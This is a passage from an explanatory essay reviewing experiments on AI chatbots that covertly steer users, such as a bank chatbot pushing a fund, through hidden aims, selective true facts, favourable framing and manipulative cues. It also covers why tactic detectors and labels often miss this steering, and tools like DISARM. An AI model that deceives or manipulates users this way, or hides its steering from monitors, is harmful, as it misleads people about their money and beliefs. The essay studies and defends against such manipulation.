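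Only one of the nine resulting scores, a general rating of persuasiveness, tracked belief shift at all. Its correlation with the size of the shift was 0.14, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The scores for the presence of persuasion strategies and for mental manipulation each had a correlation of −0.02.

The detectors can still be useful. A detector that correctly flags a clumsy guilt trip has caught an attempt to subvert the user's reasoning, even if she ignores it. But its scores don't show her, or a regulator, which conversations changed people's minds. Someone who sorted the conversations by score and read only the worst could miss many of those that influenced people most.

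Asking an AI model to predict each person's new rating worked better. Correlations between predicted and actual shifts ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, and GPT-4o did best when it had no personal information about the user. The models had each person's starting rating, which helped indicate how far it could move. Even so, GPT-4o's typical prediction was off by about 14 points, more than the average effect of a harmful aim. A warning based on such predictions would often be wrong about a particular user.

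### Steering with few tactics to catch

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine studies to test whether a chatbot needs manipulative tactics to be effective. The studies used Gemini 3 Pro and included 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view on a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two food supplements. Then they either talked to the chatbot for at least five rounds or read information cards.

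The chatbot always had a covert goal, such as getting the person to oppose the policy. Under *explicit steering*, it also had instructions to use particular manipulative cues. Under *non-explicit steering*, it had no instructions to manipulate and was forbidden to deceive the person or invent misinformation. The bank's chatbot resembles the second version because it makes true statements but has a secret preference.

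The information cards also favoured one side, so the comparison shows whether a one-sided conversation moves people more than one-sided reading. It probably understates how far the chatbot moved people compared with giving them no information.

Another AI model searched the policy conversations for eight cues, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, social pressure and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Both versions changed people's views more than the cards did, and both led more people to agree to sign a petition. The effects of the two versions didn't differ significantly, even though explicit steering produced replies with these cues more than three times as often.

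For anyone who watches for tactics, this is bad news. Suppose a conversation contains five replies and cues turn up independently at the rates above. The chance that a conversation contains no cue at all is then

explicit steering: (1 − 0.303)⁵ ≈ 16%

non-explicit steering: (1 − 0.088)⁵ ≈ 63%

Cues probably cluster in the same conversations, since a chatbot that has tried guilt once may try it again, so the true shares of conversations without any cue are likely to be higher. In well over half of the conversations with the less manipulative chatbot, even a user who could spot all eight cues would have found none. Her skill would have made her easier to steer if she took the absence of cues as a sign that the advice was impartial.

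A bank could mislead itself in the same way if its staff searched the chatbot's conversations for guilt and false urgency, found hardly any, and concluded that customers were making up their own minds. The eight cues don't include flattery or constantly returning to inflation. A longer list would catch more manipulation, but it would also flag more honest advisers.

The study could have missed a small difference, and the cues may cause other harm even when they don't change minds. The AI judge counted cues whether or not participants noticed them, so its counts don't measure how much people noticed.

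### Exceptions in finance and health

Explicit instructions to manipulate mattered in some cases. With investments, explicit steering strengthened more people's existing leanings than non-explicit steering did, and both did so for more people than the cards did. The researchers found no clear difference between the two kinds of steering in how well they brought people over from the opposite side or got them to stake a small bonus on their choice.

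With supplements, explicit steering persuaded more people to switch sides than non-explicit steering or the cards did. Non-explicit steering was worse than the cards at strengthening a view that people already leaned towards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why the chatbot did poorly on health. Its safety training may have made it stick closely to its instructions and become dull, and participants rated it as more repetitive and less knowledgeable on that topic. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they claimed to quote reviews from focus groups.

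In policy conversations, appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in people's views and behaviour, while disparaging other groups and casting doubt on the person's surroundings correlated with more change in belief. The team revised these correlations after finding an error in its data. They don't show that guilt backfires, because a chatbot may turn to guilt when the user is already resisting. Some may also be flukes, since the team tested many correlations without correcting for the number of tests. At most, they suggest that the cues people find easiest to name are not the ones that influence people most.

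Results from one country did not reliably predict results in another, particularly between India and the other two countries. On health and policy, Indian participants shifted less than others towards a firmer view but were more willing to act or give up money. Measuring only their beliefs would have made them look harder to influence than they were.

### Small stakes and no way to check

All of these experiments removed the usual ways people discover deception. The products in the first study had no names, so participants couldn't look up reviews. Akbulut and colleagues forbade participants to leave the browser window, because a quick search would have revealed that the organisations behind the petitions were invented. The experiments therefore measure how well people do when they have to decide during the conversation.

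Low stakes may also have made people careless. Participants in the policy studies could give away at most a bonus of £3 or its equivalent, and in the first study they chose on behalf of an imaginary user. People who know they are in an experiment may also assume its organisers wouldn't let a chatbot cheat them, but a bank's customer has less reason to assume this. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

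Studies of short conversations could also overestimate or underestimate how often users notice steering. Over several months, a user might come to trust a chatbot as she would a friend and stop questioning it. She might also notice that every conversation about money ends with the chatbot recommending the same fund, a pattern she could not see in ten messages. The first study excluded people with a physical or mental illness, for good ethical reasons, so it did not test some of those who may be easiest to harm.

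Telling manipulation from ordinary persuasion is still the hardest problem. Comparing a chatbot told to steer users with a neutral one shows how much those instructions add to its influence, but not whether they work by producing good arguments. In the investment studies, talking to the chatbot may simply have helped people understand the funds better than cards did. Sabour and colleagues address this problem most convincingly in their purchase scenarios. A user who states a budget and then prefers a product above it has moved against her own requirements, even if the argument sounded good.

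### Why people misjudge what influenced them

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often don't know what changed their minds, though studies that ask them assume they do. In one study, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. All four were identical, but 40% of shoppers chose the pair furthest to the right and only 12% the one furthest to the left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

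Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their own choices much as they would explain a stranger's, by considering what normally causes such a choice. Shoppers normally choose stockings for their quality, so that is the reason they give. The explanation is correct when the usual cause is the real one. A chatbot user might similarly say she chose a fund for its returns, because that is why people choose funds.

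Critics objected that the test was unfair. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller pointed out in 1978 that the influence became visible only when researchers compared many people's choices, so no single shopper could know what she would have chosen if the stockings had been in a different order. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can report accurately on thoughts they were paying attention to, especially if asked at the time, but that asking for reasons afterwards encourages guessing.

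Ben Newell and David Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), went further and suggested that the shoppers may have been right about their reasons. If they looked from left to right and kept the latest pair unless it seemed worse than the one before, they were comparing quality, as they said, and position affected only the order of the comparisons.

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found a more striking failure, which they called choice blindness. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes they used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% counting those they claimed afterwards to have noticed. Some justified their choice by features that only the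 rejected face had, such as earrings.

This shows that people can sincerely invent reasons, but not that they always do. The participants had seen the faces for only a few seconds and had no reason to care which one they preferred. They may also have had good reasons for their original choice and forgotten them. When Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013, an interviewer helped some participants recall in detail how they had chosen, and those participants detected 80% of the swaps. Careful questioning can therefore help people remember a good deal about how they made a choice, but few people are questioned this way after talking to a chatbot.

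People also tend to think that others are more easily influenced than they are themselves, which W. Phillips Davison named the third-person effect in 1983. Someone who believes this may support rules to protect other people from manipulative chatbots while taking no precautions herself. This difference alone doesn't show whether people misjudge themselves or others. Some people are harder to influence than average, and if Mercier is right that mass persuasion mostly fails, the mistake may be overestimating how gullible others are. In *Right about others, wrong about ourselves?* (2004), Karen Douglas and Robbie Sutton compared people's estimates with actual changes in attitude. Participants judged the effect on others fairly well but underestimated the effect on themselves.

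People can't learn why an AI steered them by examining their own reasoning, even if they understand it perfectly. If a researcher asked the woman with the savings why she chose the fund, she might say that the chatbot had made her worry about inflation. Newell and Shanks could fairly call that an accurate report of her reasoning. But she still wouldn't know why the chatbot kept bringing up inflation, because that reason lies in the bank's instructions.

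## Steering people with true information

Even if the bank's chatbot stopped flattering customers and repeating itself, it could still steer them towards the fund by choosing which facts to tell them. This is the hardest kind of steering to detect, because it involves no false statements or obvious tactics. Economists have modelled how much a persuader can influence even a perfectly rational listener this way.

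### A judge who knows how the test works

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to decide correctly. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely, so without further evidence she acquits everyone.

The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the result in full. If he ordered a perfect test, the judge would convict the 30 guilty defendants in every 100 and nobody else. He can get twice as many convictions with a less accurate test, one that gives a "guilty" result for every guilty defendant and for 3 in 7 innocent ones.

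| Of 100 defendants | Guilty | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Test reports "guilty" | 30 | 30 |
| Test reports "innocent" | 0 | 40 |

Half of the 60 people with a "guilty" report are guilty. When the judge sees that report, she therefore puts the chance of guilt at 50%, which is just enough to convict. When she sees "innocent", she knows the defendant is innocent. She convicts 60% of defendants although she knows that 70% are innocent, that the prosecutor wants convictions, and exactly how he designed the test.

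The prosecutor wins the most convictions when the test flags exactly 30 innocent people along with the 30 guilty ones. If it flagged one more innocent person, only 30 of the 61 people flagged would be guilty (49%), and the judge would acquit them all. If it flagged one fewer, the prosecutor would lose a conviction.

The judge decides correctly in 70 cases out of 100, because she convicts the 30 guilty defendants and acquits 40 of the innocent ones. She would also be right in 70 cases if she acquitted everyone. With the test, she convicts 30 innocent people instead of freeing 30 guilty ones, and the two mistakes count equally in the model.

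Her average belief hasn't changed either. She thinks guilt is 50% likely in 60 cases and impossible in 40, which averages out at the original 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the average always stays the same for a rational listener who knows how the persuader produced the evidence. The prosecutor gains because the judge can only convict or acquit. The test makes her suspicious enough to convict 60 defendants, and less suspicious of 40 others, whom she would have acquitted anyway.

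A stricter standard of proof would protect her. If she had to be 90% sure, she would acquit everyone under this test, and the prosecutor would have to order a test that flagged at most 3 of the 70 innocent defendants. She would then be right 97 times out of 100. The prosecutor also has to know how demanding she is. Robertson extends the example to a loss-averse judge, who weighs losses more heavily than equal gains, and finds that persuasion becomes impossible if the prosecutor underestimates her loss aversion.

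### A judge who thinks the test is fair

The theory covers people who understand where their information comes from and respond to it rationally (reviewed in Kamenica, 2019). If the judge instead wrongly thinks that the test is unbiased and that it reports "guilty" only for the guilty, she will be certain of guilt whenever she sees that report, although it is wrong half the time.

| | Judge who knows the design | Judge who thinks the test is fair |
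|---|---|---|
| Chance of guilt she infers from a "guilty" report | 50% | 100% |
| Her average belief in guilt across all cases | 30% | 60% |
| Convictions per 100 if she must be 50% sure | 60 | 60 |
| Convictions per 100 if she must be 90% sure | 0 | 60 |
| Convictions per 100 if the test flags everyone | 0 | 100 |

With the original test and standard of proof, the trusting judge convicts the same 60 people as the other judge, despite her mistake. But a stricter standard doesn't help her, because she thinks every "guilty" report meets it. The prosecutor also has no reason to stop at flagging 3 in 7 innocent defendants. If he ordered a test that flagged everyone, she would convict all 100 defendants, though only 30 are guilty.

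She might eventually notice that something was wrong, because she expects about three "guilty" reports in every ten cases and the original test gives her about six. A fair test would give six or more in ten cases only about 5% of the time. A juror who hears only one case could not work this out the way a judge who hears hundreds could.

The first judge detects all of the prosecutor's influence, but he still gets his convictions. So noticing an influence doesn't guarantee that someone will resist it, even if they reason perfectly. The first judge's knowledge does limit the damage because, unlike the trusting judge, she can ignore evidence that is too weak to help her.

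### An adviser that mentions only good news

The bank's chatbot can do much the same with past returns. Suppose the bank sells 100 funds. Thirty are worth buying, and these beat inflation over the past one, three, five and ten years. The other 70 didn't beat inflation over ten years, but 30 of them beat it over at least one of the shorter periods. The chatbot has secret instructions to quote a fund's return over one shorter period in which it beat inflation, if there is one, and to leave out everything else.

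A customer asks a chatbot about a fund, and it tells her, truthfully, that the fund beat inflation over the past three years. If she knew the chatbot's instructions, she would put the chance that the fund is worth buying at 50%, because the chatbot could say something like this about 60 funds and only 30 of them are worth buying. But if she assumes that the chatbot would also have mentioned any bad results, she will be certain that the fund is worth buying.

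The courtroom model assumes that the prosecutor cannot hide a result he dislikes. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this is realistic in American courts, since the Supreme Court ruled in *Brady v. Maryland* that prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the accused. The bank's customer in this example has no such protection. Like the prosecutor's test, the chatbot follows the same rule every time, but the customer can't read the instructions that set the rule.

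### How much the facts matter

Chatbots used to persuade people rely heavily on facts, or on claims that look like facts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 AI models. The 707 issues were politically balanced, and conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared people's opinions afterwards with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. They also randomly varied the models' instructions, which were either just to be as persuasive as possible, to concentrate on facts and evidence, or to try another technique such as storytelling.

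The instruction to use facts worked best, moving people 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction. Appeals tailored to people's moral values did worse than the plain instruction. On average, each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the versions tested, and 75% among models already trained for conversation by their developers.

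Personal information made much less difference. Hackenburg and colleagues tried telling the model what a person thought and why, and also trained models on data that included people's age, gender and politics. These methods added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1 point, which fits Shen and colleagues' finding that user profiles had no significant effect. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes another study in which customised messages did no better than a single basic argument. Conversations had no advantage in that study either, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found them 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message.

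An AI fact-checker, whose ratings closely matched those of professionals, judged 81% of the claims in the British conversations accurate. But the methods that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. When GPT-4o (March 2025 version) was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimate that a chatbot combining the most persuasive features they tested would shift people's views by 15.9 points and make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

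The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the experiments, false claims didn't make a conversation more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A chatbot with enough facts to choose from might therefore be just as persuasive without making false claims.

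Someone who knew how such a chatbot works would give its twentieth fact very little weight. On many political issues a model can find 20 true claims for either side, so a long list is little evidence that a side is right. Participants seem to have been more trusting, since an average version of the chatbot moved them 9.4 points towards whatever position it had to defend. But opinions about policy aren't estimates of probability, and someone who hears a good argument for the first time may be right to change her mind.

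Research on newer models suggests that facts matter less consistently. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave seven models the same instruction to use facts and tested them in two experiments with 19,145 people. Overall, the instruction made no difference to how persuasive the models were. It seemed to help Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, but it cut GPT-5's effect on the share of people who took the chatbot's side from 20 to 11 percentage points. Conversations with more sources and figures weren't more persuasive either. Opinions shifted most when the chatbot urged people to do something, such as sign a petition, though it may have done this mainly with people who already agreed.

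### When the true facts run out

Political issues usually have plenty of true facts on both sides, but most conspiracy theories don't. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue for or against it. When the researchers allowed GPT-4o to lie, its arguments for the theory raised belief by 11.9 points. When they instructed it to use only accurate and truthful arguments, belief rose by 4.6 points. Its arguments against conspiracy theories were about equally effective under both instructions.

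Part of the drop came from the about 15% of conversations in which the model, limited to accurate information, never really argued for the theory and often argued against it instead. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its original effect. It still made some false claims (6%), but these don't seem to explain its success, because belief rose by about 5 points even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations.

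Costello and colleagues think the model was *paltering*, which means using true statements to mislead. For example, a chatbot could truthfully say that a government agency had kept a programme secret for years, but leave out that the programme had nothing to do with the theory. A fact-checker looking only for false statements would miss this.

People often disagree about which statements are technically true but misleading, even when they are looking for them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), judges labelled the tactics that human and AI persuaders used to influence people's answers to questions. The judges agreed less about technically true but misleading statements than about any other category, scoring 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one analysis, persuaders who made such statements were more likely to succeed,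 but in another only flattery predicted success.

A rule against false statements therefore protects people best when nearly all the evidence is on one side. It protects the woman with the savings much less, because even a poor fund usually has a few good years that the chatbot can mention.

### The same facts in a different order

A chatbot can also favour one side without leaving anything out. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) uses 160 scenarios in which someone faces a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product. Each scenario has three facts in favour and three against. Models first summarised the facts neutrally, then summarised them again for an institution with an aim, such as increasing sales or enrolment. The researchers never told the models to mislead anyone.

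The models put favourable facts before unfavourable ones 4 to 17 percentage points more often than in their neutral summaries, depending on the model. They hardly ever left out an unfavourable fact. All 12 versions tested also used wording that was more favourable to the institution. For example, describing a maximum cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900" is accurate but makes the cost sound small.

Nobody tested whether these summaries influenced readers. The models also had only six facts to fit in, so they had little need to leave any out. An AI adviser with 200 facts to choose from has to omit most of them, and the customer can't easily tell whether it chose the rest to help her or to sell her something.

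### Is one-sided truth manipulation?

Lawyers and campaigners select facts openly, and few people call this manipulation. A defence lawyer would be doing her job badly if she listed the evidence against her client, and each fact she does mention may be a good reason for acquittal. The jurors know which side she is on, so they can allow for what she leaves out, and the prosecutor will tell them much of it anyway. Every adviser also has to select facts, because an answer to a question about savings would be useless if a chatbot included everything known about investment funds.

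When an adviser claims to be neutral, people reasonably assume it hasn't left out anything important. A customer who hears about a fund's three good years relies on this assumption when she concludes the fund is safe to buy. If the bank wrote the adviser's instructions so that she would make this mistake, it has deliberately caused a false belief, which is deception even if every sentence was true. The same sentence from a salesman who says he earns a commission would be much less misleading.

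But open persuasion may still be manipulative. The prosecutor in the courtroom example hides nothing, but he chooses a bad test because a good one would produce fewer convictions. Klenk's definition depends on whether a persuader cares about showing people the reasons that exist, so it could count this as manipulation. It would not count a lawyer who picks the strongest honest arguments for her client because she wants jurors to weigh them.

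When the woman asked whether she could do something better with her savings, the chatbot answered as though it were trying to find out what was best for her. The bank could reply that its name is on the chatbot, so customers should know whose interests it serves. That would be a reasonable defence if the chatbot had presented itself as a salesman.

Even if she guessed that it favoured the bank, she wouldn't know how much to discount what it said. The judge could work out that guilt was 50% likely only because she knew that the test flagged 3 in 7 innocent people. If she had known only that the prosecutor wanted convictions, she would have had to guess, and might have trusted the test too much or ignored it when it was right.

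### Asking for the other side

An obvious remedy is to ask what the adviser has left out. This works well if the question is specific and the adviser won't lie. In the example with 100 funds, asking whether a fund beat inflation over ten years would separate all the good funds from the poor ones.

A refusal to answer would be informative too. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed sellers who can't lie but can keep quiet. If buyers know a seller has the information, they should treat his silence as bad news. A seller with anything better than the worst possible news then has a reason to disclose it.

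A vaguer question, such as "What are the downsides?", lets the chatbot choose again which facts to give. It could truthfully reply that investments can fall as well as rise, which applies to good and poor funds alike. The chance that the fund is worth buying would still be 50%, but the customer might feel more confident because she thinks she has heard both sides.

She may also not know what to ask. Grossman and Milgrom's buyers know what kind of information the seller is holding back, whereas a first-time investor may not realise that a three-year record can look very different from a ten-year one. *Bayesian persuasion*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong about applying the courtroom model to persuasive AI, includes a similar objection, that in most cases nobody could list every possible state of the world. A friend who knows about investing, or a second AI system that argues the other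 side, might raise points she would not have thought of.

Asking for missing facts doesn't help when the adviser has already given them all, as most of the models in *JANUS* did. The customer could ask to see the drawbacks first, but that wouldn't correct wording that makes them sound trivial. To avoid being swayed by the wording, she could copy the figures into a table and compare them with another fund's.

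All of this depends on her thinking to ask about the drawbacks. With a salesman she probably would, because she knows he would rather not discuss them. After a calm, factual conversation with a chatbot that seemed to be on her side, she may think she has already heard the drawbacks.

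## Whether noticing manipulation protects people

Premise 5 is that people cannot resist what they do not notice. The diner who ordered water because she was driving is an invented counterexample, but real ones are easy to find. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular eBook readers to choose one book to keep from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored" and promoted these through a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

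Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score in the table is the average share of those guesses that were right, with anyone who noticed no bias scored as zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Detection score | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 2.9% | 22.4% |
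| Chatbot showed them first but described them neutrally | 3.6% | 26.8% |
| Chatbot argued for them and tried to hide it | 9.5% | 40.7% |
| Chatbot argued for them | 17.9% | 61.2% |
| Chatbot argued for them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 35.1% | 55.5% |

Almost nobody noticed the search engine's steering, but it hardly worked, since the share of people who chose a sponsored book was not much higher than the 20% expected from random choice. The chatbot that hid its persuasion also often failed with people who noticed nothing. Only 14.6% of its users reported any bias, but 59.3% chose a book that wasn't sponsored, so at least 44.7% passed over the sponsored books without reporting bias. Most of them presumably preferred another book.

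### Defences that work unnoticed

Firm beliefs can protect people in the same way as taste. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Two-thirds had a writing assistant that offered to finish their sentences and secretly favoured one side. People who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions, though only 30% of them said the suggestions were unbalanced. The comparison is rough because the researchers asked about people's original views only after the task, when the assistant might already have influenced their answers.

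People who are indifferent to a subject are harder to manipulate into acting than into changing what they say about it. For example, someone with no savings won't buy the bank's fund however well the chatbot presents it, but if he has never thought about investing, a few persuasive sentences may well change his answer on a survey.

Habits and rules of thumb need no judgement at the time, so the saver's rule of never buying on the day of a recommendation works even against tactics she has never heard of and arguments she can't answer.

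None of these defences lets people tell manipulation from honest advice, but the waiting rule does little harm, because a good fund will usually still be for sale the next day.

That leaves the more careful version of premise 5, that people resist *less often* when they don't notice the manipulation. Comparing people who noticed with people who didn't can't settle this. In the book experiment, the chatbot that didn't hide its persuasion was both easier to detect and more effective than the one that did, probably because its gushing descriptions made the persuasion obvious and also helped sell the books. People who notice may also have been harder to persuade from the start. A better test tells some people, chosen at random, about the manipulation and doesn't tell the others.

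### What people do with what they know

The best-known account of how people respond to persuasion they recognise comes from marketing research. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) criticised earlier theories for ignoring what people know about persuaders' goals and tactics and how to cope with them. In their model, buyer and seller each have goals, and the buyer adjusts her opinion of the product and the seller using her own theories about how sellers work. For example, once the woman with the savings recognises the chatbot's compliment as a sales technique, she no longer takes it as evidence that her plan is good.

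Coping can include going along with persuasion, however. *An Examination of Mediation*, a later study of the model, describes people as trying to respond in a way that suits their own goals. The diner who ordered the expensive bottle so as not to look mean was coping too. The model therefore implies that noticing should reduce persuasion mainly when following the advice would conflict with something the person wants.

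*Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) describes persuasion knowledge as covering both common marketing tactics and marketers' goals in using them. People have to bring this knowledge to mind to use it. The course notes *Persuasion and attitude change* summarise work by Campbell and Kirmani (2000) in which whether people suspected a persuasive motive depended on how easily the idea came to mind and how much attention they had to spare. A user who is busy explaining her money problems to a chatbot may have little attention left for this.

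Prompting people to be suspicious can make up for some of this. *Vigilant Against Manipulation* compared people who focus on avoiding losses with people who focus on possible gains. The two groups judged a brand alike when its manipulative intent was obvious and when nothing pointed to it. When the researchers first made the gain-focused people suspicious, they reacted much like the more cautious group. A warning may therefore help most when the signs of manipulation are visible but easy to overlook.

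### How much a warning usually helps

Forewarning means telling people before or during a message that it is meant to influence them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) says this can increase resistance by making people examine the message more closely. It cites two 2003 meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, by Wendy Wood and Jeffrey Quinn.

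Smith and colleagues take their estimate of how much warnings help from a 2010 meta-analysis by John Banas and Stephen Rains, which covered forewarning together with inoculation, a kind of advance training. It put the effect at about 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations. One standard deviation was about 22 points in Shen and colleagues' experiment with hidden aims, so an effect of that size would reduce the belief shift there by about 8 or 9 points. The harmful chatbots in that experiment moved people by about 10 points, so a warning would cancel most of their influence if it worked as well against a chatbot as in the older studies.

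Disclosure can also backfire. Smith and colleagues mention research in which people gave biased advice too much weight after a disclosure, or felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. A customer whose adviser admits earning a commission may think the adviser is unusually honest, or may worry that rejecting the advice will look like an accusation.

### An interface that exposes the chatbot

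Smith and colleagues built and tested DISARM, a tool that points out a chatbot's manipulative tactics to users while they talk to it. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warns that it could be manipulative and names the kind of pressure in that reply (emotional, cognitive or social). From then on, a small tag appears under each manipulative reply. Clicking on the reply highlights the relevant phrase and shows the name of the tactic, how it may be affecting the user, and the hidden aim it may serve. A summary in the style of a nutrition label covers the whole conversation and describes what a healthier assistant would have done.

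The team first tested a prototype on 12 volunteers, who rarely used a large panel listing every tactic so far but liked the tags. One volunteer already had "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how". Others found the manipulation so obvious that they learned nothing new from the tags, so the team made the chatbot subtler for the main experiment.

In that experiment, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money or whether to trust companies with their data. The chatbot was adapted from Shen and colleagues' and always had a harmful hidden aim. Each person sent seven to ten messages, and 238 participants had DISARM.

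| | Without DISARM | With DISARM |
|---|---|---|
| Belief shift towards the hidden aim (points) | 15.30 | 3.30 |
| Rise in confidence in own rating (points) | 11.15 | 10.73 |
| Trust that the chatbot had good intentions (1–7) | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| Rating of the advice as biased (1–7) | 4.30 | 5.55 |
| Intention to act on the advice (1–7) | 4.24 | 3.23 |

DISARM cut the average belief shift by 12 points, or 78%. This reduction is half a standard deviation, somewhat more than older research on warnings would suggest. The remaining shift was only just distinguishable from zero.

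Even without DISARM, people rated the advice's bias slightly above the middle of the scale, but they still moved 15 points. A vague sense that advice is one-sided may not protect people much.

People's trust in the chatbot's intentions fell by 0.84 standard deviations, but their intention to follow its advice fell by only 0.52. Some may have decided that part of the advice was useful whatever the chatbot's intentions, which can be a sensible response. Confidence rose by about 11 points in both groups, so talking to a manipulative chatbot seems to have made people surer of their opinions whether or not those opinions changed.

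### Resisting without confronting the chatbot

Smith and colleagues classified all 1,927 messages that DISARM users sent. In 40.5% of them, users carried on with the conversation. In 28.4%, they disputed what the chatbot said, for example by pointing out that its advice didn't fit their situation. In 24%, they tried to redirect it, for example by asking for other options. They challenged its motives in only 4.6%. One user complained that it had offered a single option and seemed to be steering her towards it.

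Some of these messages came before the first notice, so the figure understates how often users challenged after seeing it. But even if every challenge came after the notice, the rate would be below 8%. DISARM seems to have worked mostly without open confrontation. For example, a person can privately discount a compliment while replying "OK, thank you".

Users who went along with the chatbot more often moved further towards its aim, while those who argued with its claims moved less. Challenging its motives was not clearly linked to which way people moved. These are correlations, and people who were hard to persuade may have argued more.

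### Labels from the manipulator's own plan

DISARM didn't have to detect manipulation, because the chatbot supplied the labels. Before each reply, the chatbot planned which tactic and hidden aim to use, if any, and the interface displayed the plan. A real bank is unlikely to let its chatbot send customers such a plan, so a protective tool would have to work from the conversation alone.

Smith and colleagues piloted an AI classifier to label manipulation tactics in replies, but abandoned it. Two of the researchers and the classifier independently labelled the same 100 replies. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the researchers' agreement with each other ranged from 0.35 to 0.49, while the classifier's agreement with them ranged from 0.01 to 0.11. If trained people agree only moderately, it is unclear which labels a classifier should learn.

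The experiment therefore shows what accurate disclosure might achieve if somebody could provide it. A company that records its chatbot's plans could disclose them, and a regulator might require it to, but the chatbot might not follow them.

The experiment also doesn't show that DISARM made people better at telling manipulation from honest advice. Every chatbot in it was manipulative, so users had no honest advice to reject by mistake. They may just have become more suspicious, like Anna after her warning. If the same tags had appeared under an honest adviser's replies, people might have ignored that advice too. One hint of this is that after the experiment, DISARM users had less faith that AI assistants in general have their users' interests at heart (4.18 out of 7, down from 4.61), while the other group's view barely changed.

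It is also unclear which part of the interface caused the effect. The first notice alone might account for much of it. Some users may also have changed their ratings less because they guessed that the researchers wanted them to resist.

### Labels that say a machine wrote it

Many proposed laws would require a much simpler disclosure, a label on AI-written content. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested such labels on 1,601 Americans. Each participant read a message by GPT-4o about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. One group was told that an expert AI model had written the message, another was told that a human policy expert had, and a third saw no label.

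Labelling political messages as AI-generated did not significantly change how much they persuaded people, according to *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026). The messages moved people by an average of 9.74 points. The AI label changed that effect by 0.1 points compared with no label, and the margin of error rules out a change of more than about 2 points either way. Disbelief in the label doesn't explain this, since 92% of participants believed the label they saw. However, older people responded less to the AI label than to a label saying a human wrote the message.

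Other experiments have had mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey of the research, describes one where people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. In another, people who learned that advice came from an AI system thought the source less competent but were just as willing to use the advice. A label can evidently lower people's opinion of a source without changing what they do, much as DISARM reduced trust more than intention.

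Gallegos and colleagues' result does not show that readers failed to resist manipulation. The researchers had corrected the factual errors in the messages, and an argument for paying athletes is no worse because a machine wrote it, so readers could reasonably judge it on its content. The label identified the source but gave them no reason to think that anyone was trying to mislead them.

### Warnings that named a bias

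In the book experiment, by contrast, the warning told people that the chatbot would promote certain products, and labels showed which ones. Even so, the share of people who chose a sponsored book fell only from 61.2% to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance. The true drop could be 10 points or so, but even then about half of those warned would have chosen a sponsored book.

Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the labels but didn't connect them with the way the chatbot was arguing. The labels may also have drawn attention to the wrong books. Sales of sponsored books were most closely associated with the chatbot describing rival books flatly or adding doubts and caveats about them, and nothing marked those descriptions as part of the sales pitch.

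Participants also had little to lose by following the advice. The researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so they were probably as good as the others, and a reader who knew that the chatbot was promoting a novel might still want to read it. When participants later learned the full details and could swap their book for a dollar, about one in seven of those who had kept a book promoted by a persuasive chatbot did so. People might take a "Sponsored" label more seriously when more is at stake, such as their retirement.

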